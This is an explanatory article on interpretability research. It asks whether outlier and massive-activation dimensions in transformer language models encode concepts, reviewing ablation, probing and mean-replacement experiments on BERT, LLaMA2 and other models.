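# Do high-magnitude outlier dimensions in transformer activations encode concepts?

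## What is an outlier dimension, and what would it take for one to encode a concept?

An outlier dimension is a coordinate in a language model's internal vectors whose values are far larger, or vary far more, than those of the other coordinates. Most large transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, have a few. Their huge values make it hard for engineers to store all the others at low precision. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what a network's internal numbers represent, disagree about what these values are. Some think they encode concepts, and unusually clear-cut ones. Others think they are constant offsets, a signal of how common a word is, or a by-product of training. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing where these values occur in the model and what "encode" would mean.

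### The vector and the layers that read it

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a plain sum: the token's initial embedding plus the output of every layer so far. If *h* is the vector and *F* is whatever a layer computes from it, then each step is

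*h*(new) = *h*(old) + *F*(*h*(old)).

The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A *dimension* is one of those entries as the model stores it, such as number 1,415 out of 4,096. A *direction* is any line through the space, and the amount of *h* along a unit-length direction *v* is the dot product *h·v*. Every dimension is also a direction with all its weight on a single entry, but nearly all directions mix thousands of dimensions.

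The model alternates between attention layers and feed-forward layers, each of which adds to the stream. An attention layer moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the other token's value it copies to the first. A feed-forward layer processes each token separately, with a matrix multiplication, a nonlinear function and a second matrix multiplication. After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of a row with the final vector is the score for that row's token as the next token.

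In most current models these layers do not get the raw vector. The equations that Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, give for a "pre-normalised" block run: normalise, apply attention, add the result to the stream; normalise again, apply the feed-forward layer, add. One common normaliser is RMSNorm, which divides every entry by the root-mean-square of the whole vector. In the single-scale form that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, use,

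RMSNorm(*xᵢ*) = *α · xᵢ* / RMS(*x*), with RMS(*x*) = √((1/*d*) Σ *xᵢ*²),

where *d* is the number of dimensions and *α* a learned constant. (The older LayerNorm subtracts the mean first, and most trained models have a separate learned gain for each dimension, which can turn a loud one down.)

One huge entry has an odd effect on this division. Take a made-up vector with eight dimensions:

*h* = (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, −0.1, **60.0**, 0.2, −0.3)

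Its root-mean-square is about 21.2, practically all of it from the sixth entry. With *α* = 1, the outlier reaches the next layer as 2.83 and the first entry, 0.3, as 0.014. Replacing the 60 with zero lowers the root-mean-square to 0.23, so the same 0.3 arrives as 1.28, some ninety times larger. The other seven stored numbers are unchanged, but the next layer receives a vector unlike any it received in training. Deleting an outlier can therefore wreck a model whether or not the outlier carried any information. Real vectors are longer, but the disproportion can also be worse. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a largest value of 2,622 and a median of 0.2 in a sample from LLaMA2-7B, an open model from 2023.

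### Four things with similar names

Papers on "outliers" study at least four different objects, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

One kind of outlier dimension is large at most tokens. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) called these dimensions "outlier features" in *LLM.int8()*, a paper on running large models in 8-bit arithmetic. At 6.7 billion parameters, they counted about 150,000 extreme values per text sequence, all within six dimensions. Conjecture's *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* (2023) reports the same pattern in the GPT-2 family. Values in the residual stream follow something close to a bell curve, except for a few far out in the tails, which occur in the same dimensions across tokens and layers.

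A *massive activation* is a single very large value at one dimension and one token. Sun and colleagues found at most four among the roughly 40,000 values that LLaMA2-7B produces at one layer for a short sentence, typically at the first token. They also found that, by the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues, LLaMA2-7B has 10 outlier features and LLaMA2-13B has 25, none of which lies in a dimension that holds massive activations.

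Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, looked only at the final vector, which is multiplied by the unembedding matrix. In eight models they found between 4 and 38 last-layer outlier dimensions, defined as dimensions with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Most of these are not outliers in earlier layers, which suggests that their function is tied to producing the output.

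*High-variance directions* need not be single dimensions. A standard way to find them is to compute the line along which a set of vectors spreads most, then the next such line at right angles to it, and so on. The result depends on which vectors are used. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) uses the rows *γ*(*w*) of the unembedding matrix, one for each token *w*, rather than activations. It averages the products *γ*(*w*)*γ*(*w*)ᵀ over a set of tokens, adds a small constant to the diagonal for stability, and ranks the eigenvectors of the resulting matrix by eigenvalue. "High-variance" there describes the spread of the output vocabulary, so a finding about these directions does not show what dimension 1,415 does.

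Papers also differ in the criteria they use to call a dimension an outlier. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) uses the variance of a dimension's activations. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva and colleagues, 2021) uses the learned scale and bias of LayerNorm, rather than activations, in BERT, an early transformer that fills in missing words. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti and colleagues, 2022) also uses the magnitude of learned weights, but adds the requirement that disabling the dimension does unusual damage.

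| Source | Quantity | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Dettmers and colleagues | Size of the activations in a dimension | At least 6.0, in at least 25% of layers and 6% of token positions |
| Sun and colleagues | Size of a single activation | Above 100, and around 1,000 times the median or more |
| Macocco and colleagues | Median activation of a last-layer dimension over 50,000 texts | Among the top 1% of all absolute values in the layer |
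| Rudman and colleagues | Variance of a dimension across sentences | At least five times the average |
| *BERT Busters* | LayerNorm scale and bias | Both at least three standard deviations from the mean, in at least half the layers |
| Puccetti and colleagues | Learned weights, plus accuracy after disabling them | Unusual size across layers, and at least five times more damage on a test task |

The last definition in the table counts a dimension as an outlier only if removing it hurts the model, so the harm caused by removing one is true by definition and not a finding. Magnitude is also different from variance. A dimension that equals 60 for every token has a very large magnitude but no variance, so its value cannot distinguish one input from another. A dimension that varies between −30 and 30 may carry a lot of information about the input even if its average is zero.

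Counts also depend on the threshold. *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023) applied the 6.0 rule to its own models of about six billion parameters and found no outlier dimensions. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 recent open models for massive activations, and 20 met the criterion. Qwen2.5-1.5B did not, despite a peak of 7,968, because the median at that token is 13.9 and the ratio is therefore only about 574. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah avoid choosing a threshold by using kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. It equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when a few values lie very far out.

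### Why a concept should be a direction

The usual starting point is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) expresses this as a sum: if features 1 and 2 are present with strengths *x₁* and *x₂*, and have directions *W₁* and *W₂*, the activation vector contains *x₁W₁* + *x₂W₂*. In the stock example from word embeddings, the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if gender were a direction one can add or subtract. One reason to expect linear representations is that layers read the residual stream through dot products, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, whereas a nonlinear code would take several.

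The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis says that every feature is a direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, has plenty of support but is hard to refute. The survey also describes a result that gives reason for care before declaring a concept absent. Researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of a model that plays the board game Othello, and it could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. Accuracy reached 99% when the task was to tell "my" pieces from "yours", so the activations did contain the information, but organized by player rather than by color. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis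 as a family of hypotheses that differ in what they count as the same representation.

None of this is a reason to expect features to align with single coordinates, and there is one reason to expect that they won't. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, so one can rotate the whole space and adjust those matrices to compensate. The model's outputs stay the same, but each coordinate now holds a different mixture. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah did this to a trained model whose normaliser treats all directions alike, and its error barely changed. If the axes are arbitrary, a feature should spread over all *d* coordinates, with roughly 1/√*d* of its size in each. For *d* = 4,096 that fraction is 1/64, so a feature of size 10 would add about 0.16 to a typical coordinate.

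Superposition is another reason to doubt that a single coordinate encodes a single concept. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rare, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, with slight interference between them. A language model that stores more features than it has dimensions must let them share coordinates. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that, even without superposition, a model's features have no reason to line up with coordinates of the residual stream, and that earlier work had found such coordinates responding to several unrelated things.

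Outlier dimensions contradict this picture. If the axes were arbitrary, none should stand out, yet the kurtosis of the stream is far above 3, and randomly rotating the same activations brings it back to almost exactly 3. Something in training makes individual coordinates special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah provisionally attribute this to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. The theory that makes a one-coordinate concept unlikely also failed to predict the outliers, so we can't rely on it to determine what they do.

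### Three tests

*Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses three criteria that Jacqueline Harding proposed in 2023 for when a network represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to get the property wrong. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) matches each criterion with an experimental result: a classifier can detect the property from the activations, reducing the information lowers performance, and correcting it improves performance. The 2025 paper would drop the criterion about error. For a single dimension, specificity to the concept matters more. That gives three tests: the concept is *readable* from the dimension, the dimension is *selective* for it, and the model *uses* the dimension for that concept specifically.

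A probe, which is a simple classifier fitted to activations, tests whether a concept is **readable**. A typical probe computes *w·h* + *b*, where *h* is the activation vector and the weights *w* and offset *b* are learned from labelled examples, and predicts that the concept is present if the result is above zero. With only one dimension, the probe just compares that dimension's value with a threshold. Rudman and colleagues labelled a sentence 1 if its value in the chosen dimension exceeded the average plus *ε*, and 0 otherwise. They chose *ε* from a grid between −50 and 50, and reversed the inequality if that worked better.

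The accuracy of the cut-off depends on the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within each group. Suppose that along one direction sentences about women average +10 and sentences about men average −10, with a standard deviation of 20 in each group. The difference is 20, but the ratio is only 1, and the groups overlap so much that the histogram has a single wide hump. If the groups are bell-shaped and equal in size, the best cut-off is right only 69% of the time. Along another direction, the averages are +0.5 and −0.5 and each standard deviation is 0.1. The difference is a twentieth as large, but the ratio is 10, so the histogram has two narrow, separate peaks and a cut-off at zero is almost never wrong.

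*A mystery about high dimensional concept encoding*, a post by Fabien Roger, uses *crisp* to describe concepts in GPT-2 whose two classes separate cleanly. Clean separation is distinct from a large difference in activation between the classes, and methods for finding concept directions can favour either one. A classifier is trained to separate the classes, while the *mean-difference direction*, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, gives more weight to dimensions where the average shifts more. An outlier dimension's large magnitude leaves room for a large difference between the classes but doesn't guarantee that they separate cleanly.

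Readability is the weakest of the three tests because a probe can extract information that the model doesn't rely on. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), probes found a piece of information at many places in a network, but interventions on the activations showed that the network used it at only a few. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reviews several similar cases.

To encode a concept, a dimension must be selective for it. A dimension whose value rises with how common a word is might separate sentences about women from sentences about men quite well if one set contained more everyday words, and a probe would then appear to detect gender. Ruling this out requires varying word frequency, position in the text, topic and sentence length while holding the concept fixed, and checking whether the dimension's value stays about the same. It also helps to score every other dimension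 on the same task, because if hundreds of them do as well, the concept isn't specific to the outlier.

**Used.** This test requires changing the activations while the model runs. Write *v* for a direction of length one. The interventions are:

- Zero ablation: *hᵢ* ← 0
- Mean ablation: *hᵢ* ← *m*, where *m* is the average of *hᵢ* over many tokens
- Projection: *h* ← *h* − (*h·v*)*v*
- Steering: *h* ← *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength

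Projecting out *v* is the same as zero ablation when *v* points along a single coordinate. Roger's experiments used an affine variant, *h* ← *h* − (*h·v* − *m*)*v*, which sets every vector's component along *v* to a typical value *m*. He used the median for *m*. If *m* is the mean instead and *v* points along a single coordinate, this variant is mean ablation.

Replacing an outlier with zero can have a very different effect from replacing it with its mean. In the eight-dimensional example, zeroing the sixth entry multiplied the other entries by ninety after normalisation. If its mean had been 58, mean ablation would have changed them by about 3%. Mean ablation removes only the variation, which is where any information about the input must be. So a model that collapses under zero ablation but runs normally under mean ablation depends on the value being large, not on any information in its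 variation.

Showing that a model gets worse without a dimension is also not enough to show that the dimension encodes a concept. When Dettmers and colleagues set their outlier dimensions to zero, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 600–1,000%; removing the same number of random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. The outlier dimensions clearly matter, but a model that predicts all text badly will also handle gender badly, so the experiment can't show whether gender was ever stored in them. The random control is also uneven, because zeroing an entry of 60 moves the vector 300 times as far as zeroing an entry of 0.2. A better control would move the vector equally far along some ordinary direction. If a dimension does encode gender, changing it should turn "he" into "she" and leave the model's grammar and arithmetic mostly unchanged.

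Even a real concept direction will not pass that test perfectly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that feature directions are rarely exactly orthogonal, so moving along one slightly disturbs others. The outcome of steering also depends on *α*. Adding 5 to a coordinate that normally stays between −0.4 and 0.4 pushes it far outside its range, while adding 5 to one that sits near 60 may have no visible effect. Neither result is much evidence about concepts until *α* is compared with how much that coordinate normally varies.

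## Where did the idea come from that large values mark crisp concepts?

The idea grew out of experiments in which removing outlier dimensions severely degraded the model's performance. This was surprising because transformers usually tolerate damage well. Engineers could delete 30–40% of BERT's weights without a significant drop in performance. In 2021, *BERT Busters*, by Olga Kovaleva and three colleagues, found that removing 48 specific weights out of 110 million did far more harm.

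### Forty-eight weights in BERT

Each BERT layer ends with LayerNorm, unlike the pre-normalised models described above. After standardising the vector, LayerNorm multiplies entry *j* by a learned scale *γⱼ* and adds a learned bias *βⱼ*:

*yⱼ* = *γⱼ x̂ⱼ* + *βⱼ*

If LayerNorm's scale and bias for dimension *j* are both zero, its output *yⱼ* is zero for every token of every input. Kovaleva and colleagues set both to zero for dimensions 308 and 381 in all 12 layers of BERT-base, changing 48 weights (2 × 2 × 12).

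They did this after fine-tuning the model (training it further) on MNLI, a test in which it reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 56.2%, where guessing would get about a third right. As a control, they zeroed the same weights at 1,000 random pairs of other dimensions, and accuracy rose by an average of 0.3 points. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the test over five fine-tuning runs and got similar results, with a drop from 84.5% to 58.4% and no change for random pairs. They describe the original loss as "nearly 30%", meaning percentage points, which is a third of the model's accuracy.

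The damage is also visible in the text a model produces. Kovaleva and colleagues hid some words in a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* and had RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fill them in. Its answers were still sensible when they disabled two random dimensions, but when they disabled the two outlier dimensions, a "blend of comedy, action, and horror" became an "acker of comedy, dinner, and horror". The word "action" had been hidden, but RoBERTa also changed "blend", which it had been shown.

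Results on other tasks are more relevant to whether the two dimensions encode concepts, because the damage from disabling them varied by task. The table shows how many points scores changed when Kovaleva and colleagues disabled dimensions after fine-tuning.

| Task | Without 308 | Without 381 | Without both | Without a random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence imply the other?) | −2.2 | −13.7 | −27.9 | +0.3 |
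| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | −2.2 | −22.2 | −32.3 | −0.5 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | −23.4 | −4.4 | −44.1 | 0.0 |
| SST-2 (is the review positive?) | −0.6 | −3.4 | −20.8 | +0.1 |

Dimension 381 matters for grammar and 308 for similarity, roughly as one would expect if each stored a different kind of information. This is the best evidence in these early experiments that the dimensions store content, but it is shaky. The pattern was weaker in the replication by Puccetti and colleagues. Removing 308 lowered the score on CoLA (grammar) by 10 points and on STS-B (similarity) by 32, while removing 381 lowered them by 23 and 11. The STS-B score without 308 also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Puccetti and colleagues suggest an explanation for the uneven damage that doesn't involve content. Dimension 308 matters most in the last layers,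 and fine-tuning mostly changes those layers, so it can cancel part of the harm.

The sentiment task, SST-2, points away from two separate stores of information. Losing either dimension costs little, but losing both costs 20.8 points. So each dimension can apparently cover for the other, as it could if both did the same general job. (They could also both hold the same information about sentiment, which these scores can't rule out.)

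BERT could also learn to do without dimensions 308 and 381. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled both *before* fine-tuning, MNLI accuracy ended up only 1.4 points below normal. This is a lenient test, though, because fine-tuning can teach BERT these tasks fairly well even from random weights.

### Six dimensions in a larger model

Dettmers and colleagues encountered outliers the following year while working on how to store values in 8 bits. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, and the simplest scheme spaces them evenly, with 127 steps from zero to the largest entry in the vector. If that entry is 67, each step is 67/127, or about 0.53. An entry of 0.23 then rounds to zero and one of 0.38 rounds to 0.53, so a single outlier removes most of the detail from the other entries.

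Their definition of an outlier follows from this problem. They set the threshold at 6.0 because 8-bit models stopped getting worse once every dimension with values that large or larger got special treatment. They chose the other two conditions, on layers and token positions, so that only one dimension in their smallest model would count as an outlier. These choices are sensible for compressing a model, but they have no particular connection to what a dimension represents.

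The six outlier dimensions of the 6.7-billion-parameter model had large values in every layer and at about 75% of token positions. In a 6-billion-parameter model, outlier dimensions had large values in 62% of layers and at 28% of positions. Dettmers and colleagues therefore described a sudden shift at around 6.7 billion parameters, though later work disputes that threshold.

The values do not look like a signal that a concept is present. In the most common outlier dimension of the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the middle half of the values lay between −44 and −35. The values in all six outlier dimensions stayed on one side of zero. If a large value in the most common one meant "this concept is present", the concept would have to be present at three quarters of all tokens, and very few concepts worth looking for are that common. The variation in the values could still carry information. The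 quartiles are 9 apart, which is more than the entire range of most ordinary dimensions, whose values usually stay between −3.5 and 3.5.

Dettmers and colleagues then set the outlier dimensions to zero. The 600–1,000% rise in perplexity mentioned earlier would take this model from 13.3 to between 93 and 146. They also measured the average largest share of attention that a token gives to any single token. For this measurement, they zeroed the dimensions in only one layer at a time so that errors could not build up. The average fell from about 40% to about 20% across their models, and from 35% to 13% in the 6.7-billion-parameter model. Zeroing seven random dimensions lowered it by at most 0.3%.

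It is tempting to read this as a loss of meaning, since attention is how a model picks out relevant words. But a value that never changes could have the same effect. Suppose an outlier is identical at every token. After the learned matrices, it adds some fixed vector *a* to every query and some fixed vector *b* to every key. The score that determines how much token *i* attends to token *j* is then

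(*qᵢ* + *a*)·(*kⱼ* + *b*) = *qᵢ·kⱼ* + *a·kⱼ* + (*qᵢ·b* + *a·b*).

The part in brackets is the same for every *j*, so it drops out, because attention depends only on differences between scores. The term *a·kⱼ* remains, and it raises the scores of some tokens for every token that attends to them. Zeroing the outlier removes this boost and attention can spread out, even though the outlier carried no information about the text.

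### A dimension for deleting features

The link between outliers and concepts comes from a blog post that Tim Dettmers published in August 2022 to accompany his paper. He calls the post a more speculative version and warns that he could not robustly verify many of its findings. Neither paper claims that outliers encode concepts, and Kovaleva and colleagues say it is unclear why outliers emerge at all.

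According to Dettmers, a transformer has two streams of processing. One builds features that explain the input, and the other builds features that remove other features. In his example, telling cats from dogs is easier if you sharpen the features that differ, such as the eyes and ears, and discard those that don't, such as fur color. Discarding matters even more in language, which has many weak and noisy features.

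To discard a feature, a layer needs a large number with a predictable sign. Dettmers suggests that the model reserves a few dimensions for this, each with a value that is always large and nearly always has the same sign. If a dimension's value is near −60, a positive weight from it to an output pushes that output far below zero, and a nonlinear function then sets it to zero, while a negative weight pushes the output up. Since the large value is in the same dimension throughout the model, each layer can learn in advance which weights to use.

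In the extreme case, the model deletes 99 of 100 features and amplifies the last one. Dettmers calls this "discretization". The surviving feature is a discrete entity that the model can store and reuse.

He illustrates the deletion step with an example that removes features 0 and 3. It has four tokens and four dimensions, and the third dimension is the outlier. Every weight in his matrix is −1, except the weights from the outlier to outputs 0 and 3, which are +1. For the first token, output 0 is −0 − 1 + (−60) − 4 = −65, and output 1 is −0 − 1 − (−60) − 4 = 55. He then applies a softmax, which turns each row into positive numbers that sum to one, to get the last column.

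| Token | Feature 0 | Feature 1 | Outlier | Feature 3 | Product | After softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −60 | 4 | (−65, 55, 55, −65) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | −50 | −2 | (−51, 49, 49, −51) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −55 | 1 | (−55, 55, 55, −55) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | −60 | 1 | (−66, 54, 54, −66) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Dettmers's arithmetic is right, and outputs 0 and 3 do vanish, but so does everything else, so the example doesn't show how to keep one feature while deleting others. Feature 1 started as 1, 0, 0 and 2 across the four tokens, yet all four tokens end up identical because each output receives the same sum of the ordinary features. Output 1 therefore never contained feature 1 in particular.

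A small change fixes this. Each ordinary feature passes to its own output with weight 1, and the outlier adds to outputs 0 and 3 with weight 1 and to output 1 with weight 0. For the first token, outputs 0, 1 and 3 are then −60, 1 and −56, which become 0, 1 and 0 if the nonlinear function sets negative numbers to zero. The fourth token gives 0, 2 and 0, and the other two tokens give only zeros. The mechanism can therefore work, because it keeps feature 1 intact and removes features 0 and 3.

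In the repaired example, the outlier is used for deletion. The concept, if there is one, is in feature 1, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. Replacing all four outlier values with −55 would give exactly the same result, so the variation among them has no effect.

One problem with this account is that a layer that deletes the same features at every token doesn't need an outlier, since it could give those features a weight of zero or use an ordinary learned bias. An outlier is useful for deletion mainly if it is large at some tokens and small at others, so that deletion depends on context. Dettmers does have context-dependent removal in mind, and about a quarter of positions in the 6.7-billion-parameter model lack the large values. Such an outlier would carry some information about the input, namely whether to delete other features at that token, but this is very different from encoding a concept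 such as gender.

More recent papers also describe outliers as acting on other features, but through a different mechanism. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied dimensions that are large at nearly all tokens and found that they aren't tied to particular inputs. In models with such dimensions, the learned gain applied after normalisation is tiny for the outlier, for example 0.006 where the average is about 1. In the eight-entry vector from the previous section, normalisation reduced the outlier of 60 to 2.83. A gain of 0.006 would cut that to 0.017, about the same as the normalised value of the entry that began as 0.3. The outlier would then be too small to overwhelm another feature through a signed weight, but it would already have enlarged the divisor and so shrunk all the other entries by the same factor. Qiu and colleagues call this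 outlier-driven rescaling. It affects the whole vector, whereas the mechanism Dettmers proposed removes selected features. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) also treats outliers as scaling factors, but ones that adjust attention according to context.

The phrase "crisp concepts" comes from Fabien Roger, who wrote that he had seen people claim that the large features in language models are probably a sign that the models encode crisp concepts. He did not say who they were. Dettmers's post is the closest published version of the claim, but Roger may have had something else in mind. A later section covers Roger's own experiment on gender in GPT-2, which compares large directions with cleanly separated ones.

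If Dettmers's post is the source, it supports only one of two readings of the claim. Large values may be a sign that a model has crisp concepts, because a model that deletes a lot of noise ends up with clean features elsewhere. His account gives no reason to think that the large dimensions are themselves the concepts. It suggests looking for them among the features that survive the deletion.

### What a random control can establish

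Zeroing random pairs of dimensions in BERT, or random sets of seven in the larger models, had almost no effect, so the outlier dimensions matter much more than typical ones. This comparison doesn't show why, because the random dimensions also have far smaller values.

*BERT Busters* includes a control that comes closer to matching the outlier weights in size. Instead of 48 random weights, it zeroes the 24 largest biases anywhere in the model and the scales paired with them. This raised BERT's loss on hidden words from 2.30 to 3.42, about half the increase from zeroing the two outlier dimensions, which raised it to 4.53. Zeroing random weights raised it only to 2.32. Some of the large weights probably belong to the outlier dimensions, 308 and 381, because the paper defines outliers partly by their large biases. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute the severity of the full effect to size combined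 with position, since the same two dimensions are removed in every layer.

Replacing outliers does not always do more damage than replacing random channels, either. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar test on the weights of LLaMA-3.2-3B, which replaced outlier channels with the channel mean. This raised perplexity from 7.83 to as much as 61.94, while random replacements never raised it above 14.04. But in the query, key and value weights, under the loosest definition of an outlier, replacing the outliers did less damage than replacing the same number of random channels, with a perplexity of 10.97 compared to 14.04.

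The breadth of the damage is more informative than its size, because removing a dimension that stored one concept should impair one kind of ability. Removing dimensions 308 and 381 together hurt grammar, inference, similarity and sentiment, and in the corresponding RoBERTa experiment the model garbled words it could see. Such general damage would be expected if the dimensions erased information, controlled the scale of other activations or supplied a constant that later layers depend on, but it could also mask the loss of a concept.

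Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling the outlier dimensions in BERT's last layer alone barely affected its predictions, and that the loss grew as they disabled them in more of the earlier layers. BERT predicts the hidden word from the last layer's vector, so if the prediction needed to read something directly from the two dimensions, removing them there should have hurt. Most of the harm seems to come from how the missing values affect the layers between the removal and the prediction.

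## Do the very largest values say anything about the input?

The experiments on BERT and on 8-bit models set outliers to zero, which removes both their size and any information in their variation. In 2024, Sun and colleagues separated the two for massive activations, the most extreme values in the residual stream. LLaMA2-7B collapsed when they set four of these values to zero, but ran normally when they set the same four to their usual values.

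### Where the values occur and how much they vary

In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline, so a text has four of them if it contains a full stop or newline and two otherwise. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30 of 32. LLaMA2-13B has them only at the first token, whatever that token is, in dimensions 2100 and 4743. Mixtral-8x7B has them at the first token, at punctuation marks, and at words such as "and" and "of". Sun and colleagues suggest that the model stores them at tokens like full stops because overwriting those tokens loses little meaning.

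Across 100 texts, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the next averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0. Both standard deviations are about 5.5% of the size of the mean, compared with about 1% in LLaMA2-13B. An entry of median size in LLaMA2-7B averaged 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so it often changes sign from one text to the next.

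Even so, a standard deviation of 141 is 470 times that of the median-sized entry, so the variation could carry plenty of information about the text, though only an intervention can show whether the model uses it.

### Zero or average

Sun and colleagues intervened once per model, at the layer where the massive activations first appear, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. They measured perplexity on three collections of text and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

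| Model and change | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | PG-19 perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B, set to average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B, set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
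| LLaMA2-13B, set to average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Guessing would score about 40% on the five tests, so the models with zeroed values had lost all measurable ability. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. A common weakness of this control is that it changes the vector far less, but the average condition addresses this by keeping the values large.

A bias is a term that is the same for every input, like *b* in *y* = *Wx* + *b*. Fixing a massive activation at its average turns it into such a term. If the model had used the 5.5% variation to distinguish a recipe from a contract, for example, this change would have made its predictions worse, but perplexity rose by at most 0.02. The model depends on the values being large but makes almost no use of how they differ between texts.

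The test could miss information that matters only rarely, because it averages over many texts. The replacement also leaves the values at the tokens where they formed, so later layers can still use them to identify the first token or the first full stop. This is information about the input, but it concerns position and punctuation.

### How a model builds the constant

Such a constant is useful to a model because of how attention works. The weights that a token gives to itself and earlier tokens must sum to one, so an attention head (one of several attention computations run in parallel in a layer) has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. Trained models put much of it on a few tokens called attention sinks, usually including the first token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how massive activations, which they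 call spikes, help produce these sinks in the Llama and Qwen model families.

**A feed-forward layer writes the spike.** In these models, a feed-forward layer computes

*F*(*h*) = *W*(down) · (SiLU(*W*(gate)*h*) ⊙ *W*(up)*h*),

where *h* is the normalised vector, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a nonlinear function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. At the tokens that end up with spikes in LLaMA2-7B, SiLU has little effect, so the layer multiplies two linear functions of *h* together. For the few dimensions that spike, a single direction *s* dominates the result:

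*F*(*h*)ₖ ≈ *λₖ*(*s·h*)².

Squaring makes this formula very sensitive to direction. In LLaMA2-7B, a normalised vector has length √4096 = 64, ignoring the learned gains. Its component along *s* is about 1 if it points in a random direction and 64 if it points exactly along *s*. The squares are about 1 and 4,096, so one layer can produce an enormous value at one token and almost nothing at the others. The spiking dimensions have different strengths *λₖ* but nearly the same *s*, so they spike together in almost fixed ratios.

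The first token points along *s* because it can attend only to itself, so the early attention layers act on it as a fixed matrix, which turns almost any vector towards *s*. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary in first position, and 31,887 of LLaMA2-7B's 32,000 tokens produced a spike. The proportion was at least 98.4% in all seven models they tested. The same tokens rarely produce a spike later in a text. Full stops and newlines attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so those layers act on them in a similar way. This is more direct evidence than the averaging experiment that a spike depends very little on a word's meaning.

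The residual stream is a running sum, so a spike persists until another layer cancels it. The middle layers typically add values to the spiking dimensions that are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the spike. Near the end of the model, one or more layers write a value of about the same size and opposite sign. In LLaMA2-7B, the feed-forward part of layer 31 does this. The spike is therefore gone by the time the unembedding matrix scores the next token, and it can affect the prediction only through its effect on earlier layers.

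Normalisation makes the vector nearly constant. Suppose dimensions 1415 and 2533 have their average values, 2,556.8 and −1,507.0. After RMSNorm, again ignoring the gains, they become 55.1 and −32.5, while an ordinary entry of 0.2 becomes 0.004, so almost nothing specific to the token remains. If both spikes are 5.5% larger in another text, the divisor also grows by 5.5%, and the next layer still receives 55.1 and −32.5. Dimension 1415's standard deviation of 141 therefore barely affects the next layer's input as long as the two values rise and fall together, as their nearly fixed ratio implies. This helps to explain why replacing them with their averages did no harm.

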